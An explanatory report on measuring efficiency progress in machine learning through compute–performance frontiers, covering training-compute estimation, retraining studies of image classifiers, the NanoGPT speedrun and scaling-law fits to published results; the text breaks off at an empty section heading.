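# Compute–performance frontiers as a measure of efficiency progress in machine learning

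## What the frontier curve is and how to read it

A compute–performance frontier shows the least computation anyone has needed to build a machine learning model of a given quality. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, by doing a huge amount of arithmetic on example data. More arithmetic generally produces a better model, but researchers also keep finding ways to get an equally good model with less. Comparing frontiers from different dates is one way to see how fast that happens.

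Forecasters and governments care about the rate, because a model that only the richest developers can afford to train this year may be within reach of many more a few years on. The rate is hard to pin down, though. In a newsletter essay Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected the published estimates for language models and found error bars running from about 1.1× to 300× per year. ("3× per year" means that after a year the same performance takes a third as much compute.)

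Most of the literature calls this trend algorithmic progress. The Epoch AI essay acknowledges that the name is slightly wrong, since better training data also lowers the compute requirement. Efficiency progress is a safer term for the whole fall in compute needed to reach a given performance, whatever the cause. Algorithmic progress can then refer only to the part due to model design and training method.

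### Training compute

One axis of the frontier is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, whatever chips performed them. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. (FLOP per second, a confusingly similar name, is the speed of a chip.) For language models a short formula gives a good first estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads during training. If the developer trains on the same data several times, D counts the tokens each time. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations needed per token. In the forward pass through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward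 pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding 4N.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This figure is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

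The formula is approximate because Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters of the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. They also dropped the term for attention computation, which relates each token to the ones around it. That term is small unless the text is very long compared with the width of the network.

The formula needs a further adjustment for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion per token, setting N to 100 billion would overstate its training compute tenfold and make it look much less efficient than it is.

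Developers often don't disclose N and D. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the group's database of notable models, describes another way to estimate training compute. It multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed a real run achieves, typically 30–50%. For example, training the image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 30% of peak speed, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

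The same documentation grades each figure by its margin of error at 90% confidence. A "confident" estimate should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10, and a "speculative" one within 31. GPT-4's estimate is speculative. These margins are wide for measuring a trend, because at 3× per year, a tenfold error in one model's compute equals about two years of progress.

The count also covers only the run that produced the model. It excludes failed attempts and automated searches for a good design, a limitation that Hernandez and Brown (2020) acknowledge in their own measurements in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to produce its answers, is a separate quantity.

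### Performance

The other axis is performance, which researchers can choose to measure in more ways. Many who work on language models use loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. It falls smoothly but very slowly as compute increases. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by only about 11%.

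Accuracy, the share of questions or images a model gets right, is easier to grasp but less regular. Hernandez and Brown remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are five-point gains. Game scores can be even less regular. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game in which a model needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Instead of using the score as the unit, they describe a model by the least training compute that a model of any size in the same family (models of different sizes trained with one recipe) needs to reach that score.

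The frontier method also expresses performance gains as multiples of compute. This makes it possible to compare a five-point gain on one test with a reduction of a tenth in the loss on another, which otherwise have no common measure.

We still have to choose which score to hold fixed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a hard metric such as loss, from capability, the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance improves continuously with compute, while a capability may emerge abruptly. So a frontier at a fixed loss may move at a different speed from one at a fixed exam score, even for the same models.

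### From a cloud of models to a curve

Each model is a point on a plot of score against compute. One model Pareto-dominates another if it uses no more compute, scores no lower, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The frontier at a given date consists of the models released by then that none of the others dominates.

A newer model with a better final score can be less efficient than an older one. Hernandez and Brown plotted accuracy against compute during training for several image classifiers. GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet, the landmark 2012 classifier, at every amount of compute. VGG-11 also finished more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed more compute to reach each level of accuracy along the way.

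To turn the frontier into a trend, fix a performance level P and ask what it cost at each date. The fixed-performance curve is

C*(P, t) = min { C_m : S_m ≥ P and d_m ≤ t }

where C_m, S_m and d_m are the training compute, score and release date of model m. In words, it is the least compute of any model released by date t that scores at least P. (With loss, where lower is better, the condition becomes S_m ≤ P.) As time passes the value can only stay put or drop, so the curve is a descending staircase. It has no value at all until some model first reaches P, which is why some authors call what it measures catch-up progress.

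An invented example makes the procedure concrete. None of these five models exists, and the target score is 60.

| Model (invented) | Release | Score | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect on the curve at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 62 | 1 × 10²⁴ | starts it |
| B | July 2023 | 61 | 2 × 10²⁴ | none: A dominates B |
| C | January 2024 | 63 | 2 × 10²³ | lowers it fivefold |
| D | January 2025 | 60 | 5 × 10²² | lowers it fourfold |
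| E | January 2024 | 55 | 1 × 10²² | none: misses the target |

B is not on the frontier because it came out after A, used twice the compute and scored lower. E is on the frontier because it used the least compute of the five, but it scored below the target of 60. That leaves A, C and D. The base-10 logarithms of their compute are 24, 23.3 and 22.7, and a straight line through those values falls by about 0.65 a year. Efficiency progress at this target is therefore about 4.5× per year (10^0.65 ≈ 4.5).

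People often quote the same rate as a halving time, the time in which the requirement falls by half. If the requirement shrinks by a factor g each year, then after m months it stands at g to the power −m/12 of its starting value. Setting that equal to one half gives

halving time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

with logarithms to any base. In the example log g is the slope itself, 0.65 in base 10, and the answer is 5.6 months. Published figures convert the same way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, report a halving time of about 8 months, which is 2.8× per year. The median slope of 16× per year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* means a halving time of about three months.

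A trend fitted to only three points is fragile. When the dates are evenly spaced, the best-fitting slope depends only on the first and last points, so C's compute doesn't affect it. If the estimate for D were off by a factor of 3, which is well within the usual margin of error, the true rate could be as low as 2.6× or as high as 7.7× per year. The result is just as sensitive to the choice of target. At a target of 55, model E qualifies, and the compute requirement falls a hundredfold in the first year and not at all in the second. At a target of 62, D no longer qualifies, and the remaining data cover a single year, in which the requirement falls fivefold.

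### Less compute, or more performance

A moving frontier can be read along the compute axis, as less compute needed for the same performance, or along the performance axis, as more performance from the same compute. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. They plot performance against dollars rather than operations, but the geometry is the same. The curve shifts to the left, and because it rises from left to right, it also shifts up.

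The access effect matters most to a small developer, because it determines when last year's best model becomes affordable. The largest developer could already afford that model, so it benefits instead from getting better performance for the same budget.

The two readings can look very different in the same data. In the invented example, the best score available for 10²⁴ FLOP or less was 62 in January 2023 and 63 in both January 2024 and January 2025. It rose by one point in two years, while the compute needed for a score of 60 fell twentyfold. Nobody in the example used the newer recipes at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the data don't show what score those recipes could have reached with that much compute.

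Sometimes the two readings really do differ. Pilz and colleagues note that classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better method can still reduce the compute they need but can hardly improve their accuracy. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, also makes the readings differ. According to the Epoch AI essay, it moves the curve left without making higher capabilities possible at the largest budgets, because it depends on a stronger model already existing.

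### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers use the fixed-performance curve to compare dates and the compute-equivalent gain to compare methods. The gain is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) devised it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator.

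1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C and without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same compute C and with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

In their toy example, the enhanced model matches a plain model with five times the training compute, so the gain is 5. The third step is the hardest because it concerns a model that may not exist, and it often yields only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute, which puts the gain above 20 on those tests. They warn against generalizing from such a number. A calculator helps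 with arithmetic, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the reference has 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Actual compute had grown 300,000-fold and they estimated a 25-fold efficiency gain, which implies that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They describe this result as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

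### Why cheaper chips do not show

The curve measures compute in operations, so a fall in hardware prices doesn't move it. If chip prices halved, a training run would cost less but use the same number of FLOP. The curve also doesn't distinguish between number formats. Chips work faster with lower-precision numbers, but Epoch AI's database counts an operation the same at any precision.

Counting only operations deliberately leaves out hardware, to separate improvements in models from improvements in the machines that run them. The omitted effects can be large. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had fallen by a factor of 10 in four years. For the same accuracy target, entrants to a contest called DawnBench cut the cost of training from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in under a year. A dollar figure reflects newer chips,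 cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip's speed, along with any reduction in operations. Converting between the two measures also requires hardware prices.

### One number for the whole curve

So far, this report has described each gain with a single number, which assumes that a method that saves two thirds of the compute on a small model saves the same fraction on a huge one. On a plot of performance against the logarithm of compute, suppose the old method traces a straight line. If the new method's line has the same slope but lies further to the left, it saves the same factor of compute at every level of performance, and one number per year describes the whole curve. If the slopes differ, the factor changes with the level of performance, so a single number is not enough.

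Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the assumption out. They model capability as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

and hold the slope k fixed, so that all progress has to appear as a rise in b. A rise of Δb over a year then divides the compute requirement by exp(Δb/k) at every level of capability. They name this as the most important shortcoming of the approach. Requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, and they did not have enough data to find out.

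Another invented example shows what goes wrong when k changes. Suppose the old method scores 40 at 10²² FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches 50 at 10²³ and 60 at 10²⁴. The new method also scores 40 at 10²² but gains 20 points per tenfold increase, so it reaches 60 at 10²³. The two methods need the same compute to score 40, but the new one needs 3.2 times less to score 50 and 10 times less to score 60. A laboratory that compared them only at 10²² FLOP would see no reason to switch.

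Because the two methods' lines aren't parallel, the gain also depends on which method's score is used as the target. At 10²³ FLOP, the old method scores 50 and the new one scores 60. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute the old method would need to score 60, which gives a 10-fold gain. Measuring instead how much less compute the new method would need to score 50 gives a 3.2-fold gain.

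Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, deal with this by making the gain a function of compute. They define f(C) so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A parallel shift is the special case in which f is constant, and the usual single multiplier is the value of f at one value of C. A quoted gain therefore means little without the old method it refers to and the scale at which it was measured. For example, the figure of 7.5 million for effective compute relies on the 25× gain that Hernandez and Brown measured on image classifiers of AlexNet's quality and then applied to vastly larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of extrapolation is unsafe for some of the biggest advances in language modelling.

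### Where the estimates come from

Ideally one would have C*(P, t) for every target and date, with each method tried at each scale. No one has such complete data, and the estimates differ mainly in how they fill the gaps. Hernandez and Brown produced new data by training old and new image classifiers to one fixed accuracy. Ho and colleagues (2024) used published results, to which they fitted a scaling law, a formula for how loss depends on model size and data, with extra terms for the passage of time. The MIRI analysis groups released models into bands of similar capability and fits lines to the falling compute within each band, much as in the example of A, C and D. Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, so the 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper first merges 38 of them into one scale and estimates progress on that. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, swapping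 model components in and out to measure how much compute each one saves. Prices also provide evidence, by showing what it costs to train or use a model at a given performance, but they reflect changes in hardware as well.

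## Retraining models to a fixed target

The most direct way to trace a fixed-performance curve is to take training methods from different years, run each one until it reaches the same score, and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown started this line of work in 2020 with a study of image recognition, where they found that the compute required fell 44-fold in seven years. A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible has since produced another long series of similar measurements.

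### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown took their target from AlexNet and their task from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images. They required a "top-5" accuracy of 79.1%, which means that for 79.1% of the test images the right label is among the model's five best guesses. An open-source version of AlexNet reaches that level after 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. (The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, but researchers did not all test their models in the same way.)

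They compared 16 models. For nearly all of them they used open-source code, much of it written for the programming library PyTorch, and did little tuning of their own. The designers of EfficientNet-b0, the newest of the 16, supplied its training figures themselves. The count for each model works like this:

training compute = epochs × operations per image × 1.28 million × 3

"Epochs" means the number of passes the model needed to reach 79.1%, which is usually far fewer than in a full training run. The operations per image cover only the forward pass. The published totals are three times the product of epochs, operations per image and number of images, which fits the usual allowance for the backward pass. For AlexNet the formula gives 90 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 3, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

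When they came out, six of the models set a new low for the compute needed to reach the target. The dates in this table come from a companion post by OpenAI, where the study originated.

| Model | Date | Epochs to target | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Reduction since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3× |
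| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44× |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but reached the target in 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet needed 24 epochs but used less than a fifth as much compute per image as AlexNet. In the trend through the six points, the training compute needed to reach the target halves every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× per year.

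Hernandez and Brown compare this result with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which gives a factor of 11 over seven years. The 44× counts only operations, so it includes no hardware gains, and the two factors multiply. If the price of an operation fell 11-fold over the same period, training a classifier to AlexNet's level became about 480 times cheaper.

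Some details of the training recipe greatly affect the count but hardly affect the finished model. One is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The original recipes cut it tenfold at epoch 31, and many models reached the target in that epoch. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a smooth decline, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. EfficientNet-b0's figure also comes from a special run, which used one epoch of warmup (an initial period at a low learning rate) instead of the usual five. The model needed only four epochs to reach the target, so the usual warmup would have been longer than the whole run.

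Hernandez and Brown argue that, if anything, the comparison is unfair to the newer models. Only AlexNet's designers tuned their model for AlexNet's level of accuracy, while later designers focused on the final score rather than the first few epochs. Tuning the newer models for early training could therefore only raise the 44× estimate. They also believe the open-source AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original, which would make the old method look slightly better than it was.

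### Comparisons between two models

For translation and games, Hernandez and Brown had no such series and compared models in pairs, mostly from published figures. Their largest gain comes from translating English into French. An older system called seq2seq used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in its base version three years later, and its designers reported that it matched seq2seq about 20% of the way through training. The gain is therefore

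4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

which means a halving every six months, far faster than in image recognition.

With only two models, there are no intermediate points to check the trend against, so an error in either one directly changes the estimated rate. If the Transformer had matched the earlier model after 15% of its training instead of 20%, the gain would be 81×, and after 25% it would be 48×. The rate also depends on which models are chosen. The Transformer was an exceptional advance, so a trend that ends with it includes a jump that may not recur for years. The starting point, seq2seq, is listed by OpenAI as an ensemble, a group of models that produce an answer jointly. Ensembles use a lot of compute for the accuracy they add, which makes the starting point look less efficient. Compared with GNMT, a translation system from 2016, the larger version of the Transformer needed 9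 times less compute after one year, a halving every four months.

The game results cover even shorter periods. AlphaZero matched the Go program AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute about a year later. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, to the same skill with 5 times less compute. The gap between the two Dota runs is two months in the paper and three in the companion post, which changes the halving time from about 25 days to nearly 40. OpenAI Five also had to adapt to a changing game during the original run, because the publisher adjusted Dota's balance about every two weeks over the ten months of training. The rerun started from scratch on the final version. Hernandez and Brown treat the Go and Dota figures separately from the rest because each comes largely from one team improving its own system.

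### An easy target or a hard one

The 44× figure applies to one level of accuracy and might have been different at another. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later studied image recognition with a statistical model fitted to published results, gave a reason to expect this. Early models can soon reach an easy target with more compute, which leaves later designs less compute to save. A hard target may lie on the flat part of the old design's learning curve, where each extra point of accuracy takes a lot of compute, or beyond anything the old design can reach. The same new model then looks like a much bigger advance.

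A small difference in target accuracy can substantially change the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 points over the remaining 28. Hernandez and Brown note that they would have calculated a gain of 30× instead of 44× if its training had stopped at 62 epochs. They mention this as a limitation and saw no simple way to correct for it.

How efficient a model looks also depends on the target. A developer who wants 93% accuracy builds a bigger network than one who wants 79%, and the bigger network uses more compute than necessary to reach 79%. ResNets came after GoogLeNet and are more accurate, but none is on the frontier in the table. Even ResNet-18, the most efficient one tested, needed about 60% more compute than GoogLeNet. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy, which made it 2.1 times as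 efficient at that level with no new design ideas.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also tests a second threshold, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. The training compute needed to reach it fell tenfold from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-b1, a halving time of 17 months, compared with 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the level chosen and were surprised that the two were so close.

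This is only slight reassurance, because the second rate rests on a single pair of models, tested on the same collection of images. The published numbers are also inconsistent. OpenAI's table gives the compute of the two models as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days (one such unit is a trillion operations a second for a day), a ratio of about 23 rather than 10, which would make the halving time about a year. The safest reading is that the 16 months describe progress at AlexNet's accuracy, and that the evidence for the same pace at higher accuracies is thin.

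### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The copy has 124 million parameters and took the equivalent of 45 minutes to train on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Another researcher, Keller Jordan, turned this into a contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which anyone can try to reach the same loss on eight H100s in less time.

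The target is a loss of 3.28 on a held-out part of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. To reach it, the model must assign the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8% over roughly 10 million tokens. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's documentation from early 2025, sets out the rules. Contestants may change nearly everything about the model and its training, but not the streams of tokens used for training and testing. Results vary from run to run, so each entry needs enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target.

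METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, each with its code and a description of what changed. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), posted on 28 October, reports the latest and by far the largest improvement.

| Date | Record time | Speedup over the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8× |
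| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9× |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 15× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× |
| Before Brunborg's entry | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403× |

The fall was steep in the first eight months because Karpathy had copied a plain, old design, which contestants could speed up with methods published since. METR used an AI coding tool to sort the records by the origin of their main idea. Up to March 2026, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7× speedup, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6×, which multiply to roughly the total of 31×. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones.

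The one early invention was Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule for turning a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Muon cut the record training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Most other steps were less inventive. For example, switching to a newly released library for computing attention saved 30% of the training time. In the comments on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor responsible for most of that 20% called the improvements "pretty surface level" and said they came from six months of spare-time interest in language models.

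### Fewer operations or better engineering

Speedrun records measure training time, while a compute–performance frontier measures operations. Contestants can save time without saving operations by keeping the chips busier or using lower-precision numbers. To separate these speedups from savings in operations, Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), had AI tools estimate the training tokens and operations behind each record, then compared the fall in operations with the fall in time.

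The curves nearly coincide. Over the whole contest up to early 2026, sources of speedup other than fewer operations account for only about 1.1×. The contest's documentation provides a rough check. By early 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold, while the number of training tokens had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. For a model of roughly constant size, operations fall in proportion to tokens, which leaves a factor of 1.1 for everything else.

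This 1.1× is a net figure that understates the gains from pure engineering. Spreading the optimizer's work across the eight chips cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, a software upgrade cut it to 12.0, and a switch to 16-bit numbers later cut it from 8.2 to 7.8. Together, these three steps gave a 1.33× speedup. Other changes must have made the chips less efficient, so some of the engineering probably only recovered lost speed.

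The starting point matters here as well, because Karpathy's 2024 code was already highly optimized, which left engineers less to gain. Gundlach infers a further 2.25× from better use of the hardware, based on the fall in the cost of reproducing GPT-2 between 2019 and 2024, but he warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. METR also cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill, whose yearly rate for operations is close to Gundlach's but who estimates that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019. A rate of 1.65× per year compounds to only about 33× in seven years, so Whitfill's total leaves roughly another 20× for engineering, far more than Gundlach's 2.25×.

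Gundlach's rate of 1.6× per year in operations comes from treating the contest as a compressed replay of what the field learned between GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026, which spreads a gain of about 30× over seven years (30^(1/7) ≈ 1.6). Over the contest's own 22 months, a 31-fold improvement would be about 6.5× per year. Treating the contest as a replay is sensible for the early records, which mostly brought in published techniques. It is less convincing for the later ones, because nobody would have invented many of those tricks without the contest.

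The annual rate depends on which 2026 record is used as the endpoint. Taking the same seventh root of the reduction in training time gives 1.8× per year for the 39.9-second record and 2.4× for the 6.7-second one.

The speedrun rate agrees with the controlled experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, which imply 1.58× per year between 2012 and 2023 for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, and it doesn't hold for 2019 to 2023, the years that both studies cover. The experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× over that period, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. He suspects that some speedrun tricks don't work on larger models or fit the contest too closely, and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

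### Tuning to the contest

Hundreds of attempts to reach the same loss on the same text will produce tricks that are useful for little else. Jordan concedes in the documentation that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. In October 2024 he scaled the recipe of the time from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage, for 2.5 times less money than Karpathy's version. At the original size, the recipe was then about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's. The targets differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but most of the gain, though not all, seems to have survived a twelvefold increase in size.

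The contest's medium track, which starts from a model with 350 million parameters, supports the same conclusion. Gundlach found gains there very similar to those on the small track, with a slight advantage for the smaller models. This is weaker evidence than a second contest would be, because most of the medium track's improvement came in essentially one step, when contestants carried over what they had already found on the small track. The result shows that the techniques worked at nearly three times the size, but not that independent research at that size would have progressed at the same pace.

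Some ideas from the contest have been used well beyond it. According to METR, the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), credits the contest with many of the recent improvements in nanochat, his small training project.

Brunborg's 6.7-second record is harder to interpret. The computer's CPUs are mostly idle while the H100s train the model, so Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table lists the tokens that most often followed a given short sequence. The model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The method cut the record time by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

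The hints help most where the test text repeats something in the table. The test set includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, while the record model's loss is below 0.2. Brunborg points out that most of the total gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and birthday wishes. Even so, a model that reaches the contest's fixed average loss of 3.28 partly by looking things up probably has different strengths from one that reaches it by training alone. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, also leaves out the compute used to build and search the table.

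Small changes to the timing rules also matter more when runs are very short. In early 2025 the organizers changed how they timed the start of a run and banned one slow software setting, which together added nearly 4 seconds to the standing record. That was about 2% of a three-minute run, but it would be more than half of the current record. Gundlach had already recommended that anyone generalizing from future records count operations and training tokens instead of seconds.

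### What a fixed target leaves out

Retraining gives more reliable measurements than any comparison of released models, because every model faces the same test and researchers calculate its operations from known quantities instead of estimating them from chip-time. The measurements still leave out the resources spent finding each improvement, and METR notes that the speedrun's history contains only the ideas that worked.

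Because the data stay fixed, improvements in data don't show up either. In January 2025 a speedrunner beat the then-current record with a better tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The new tokenizer saved a good deal of computation by nearly halving the vocabulary, but it broke the rules by changing the token streams. Gundlach estimates that adding progress in data since 2019 would raise the total gain from about 30× to about 300×, or 2.2× per year, closer to the 2.8× that Ho and colleagues obtained from published results.

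That extra factor of ten is uncertain, and only part of it comes from better text. Karpathy's copy of the small GPT-2 matched the original's HellaSwag score after training on under 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion for OpenAI's model. But OpenAI trained on a smaller collection of text many times over, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout. Gundlach suspects that better text would give only a 2–4× gain if the amount stayed the same. Karpathy's text may also suit HellaSwag particularly well.

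Speedruns also use far less compute than large training runs. By the usual formula, Karpathy's baseline took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over a million times less than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A method whose advantage grows with compute might therefore look unremarkable in a speedrun, and Gundlach found no entry that was clearly a method of this kind.

The largest omission may be the advances that first made the target reachable. AlexNet was more accurate than any earlier system, and matching it with the methods of 2011 would have taken far more compute than AlexNet used. Since nobody ran this experiment, the curve starts at AlexNet and leaves out the gain that AlexNet itself made. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well if it had been scaled up. They think advances of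 this kind might add a factor of 100 or more to the efficiency gains they measured, so they consider 44× a probable underestimate of progress in image classification.

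## Scaling laws fitted to published results

Retraining works only for methods that someone is willing to run again. For most models, the public record is a paper with a test score, a date and enough detail to work out the training compute. A regression fitted to a few hundred such records can produce a fixed-performance curve without any new training, even if no two models reached the same score.

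The simplest version is the straight line from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, with a steady yearly gain r written in:

performance = k × log(compute) + r × year + constant

Here r is the yearly gain in performance at fixed compute and k, as before, is the gain per unit of log(compute). The log(compute) needed to reach a given level of performance falls by r/k each year, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Both r and k are fitted, and k is the harder one to measure.

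### Image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this approach to 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from each paper. They left out re-implementations of older models, whose reported scores they did not trust, and models designed by automated search. Their measure P is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first guess is right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so instead of a straight line they used the product of two S-shaped curves:

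P = σ(C) × σ(D)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) runs from 0 to 1. With the fitted values filled in, the two inputs are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × log(training images)

The logarithms are natural, and compute and the number of images are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used. A shortage of either compute or data keeps a classifier's accuracy down. The formula gives about 61% for AlexNet itself, close to its actual accuracy of roughly 63%.

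Each year adds 0.159 to C, so the natural logarithm of compute can fall by 0.159/0.154 ≈ 1.03. This cuts compute by a factor of 2.8 per year, a halving time of about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the model to many random resamples of their data (bootstrapping) and report a mean halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. The interval includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown got from retraining.

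This rate leaves out the small yearly rise in D. With that included, the rate depends on the target accuracy. The halving time is 7.7 months for 60%, 6.7 months for 80% and 0.67 months for 88%. The last figure mostly reflects the shape of the formula. With AlexNet's training images and the methods of 2012, the accuracy ceiling σ(D) is about 0.86, so no amount of compute could have produced an accuracy of 88%. Once the ceiling rises past the target, the compute required falls from infinity to a finite amount, so the measured progress is very large.

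Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for improvement among algorithms, compute and data. The method turns AlexNet into a later model by changing the date (which represents algorithmic progress), the compute and the data one at a time. The accuracy each change adds depends on the order of the changes, so the method averages over all orders. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, 65% of the improvement comes from algorithms and 35% from compute. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and later model, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. Across all comparisons, algorithms and compute mattered about equally, though algorithms mattered more in the early years.

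Erdil and Besiroglu had little data for a formula with this many unknowns. Quite different sets of coefficients often fitted the data about equally well, so they had to add assumptions that favour small coefficients. They also assumed a constant pace of progress, because they could not have detected a change in it.

### From losses to a halving time

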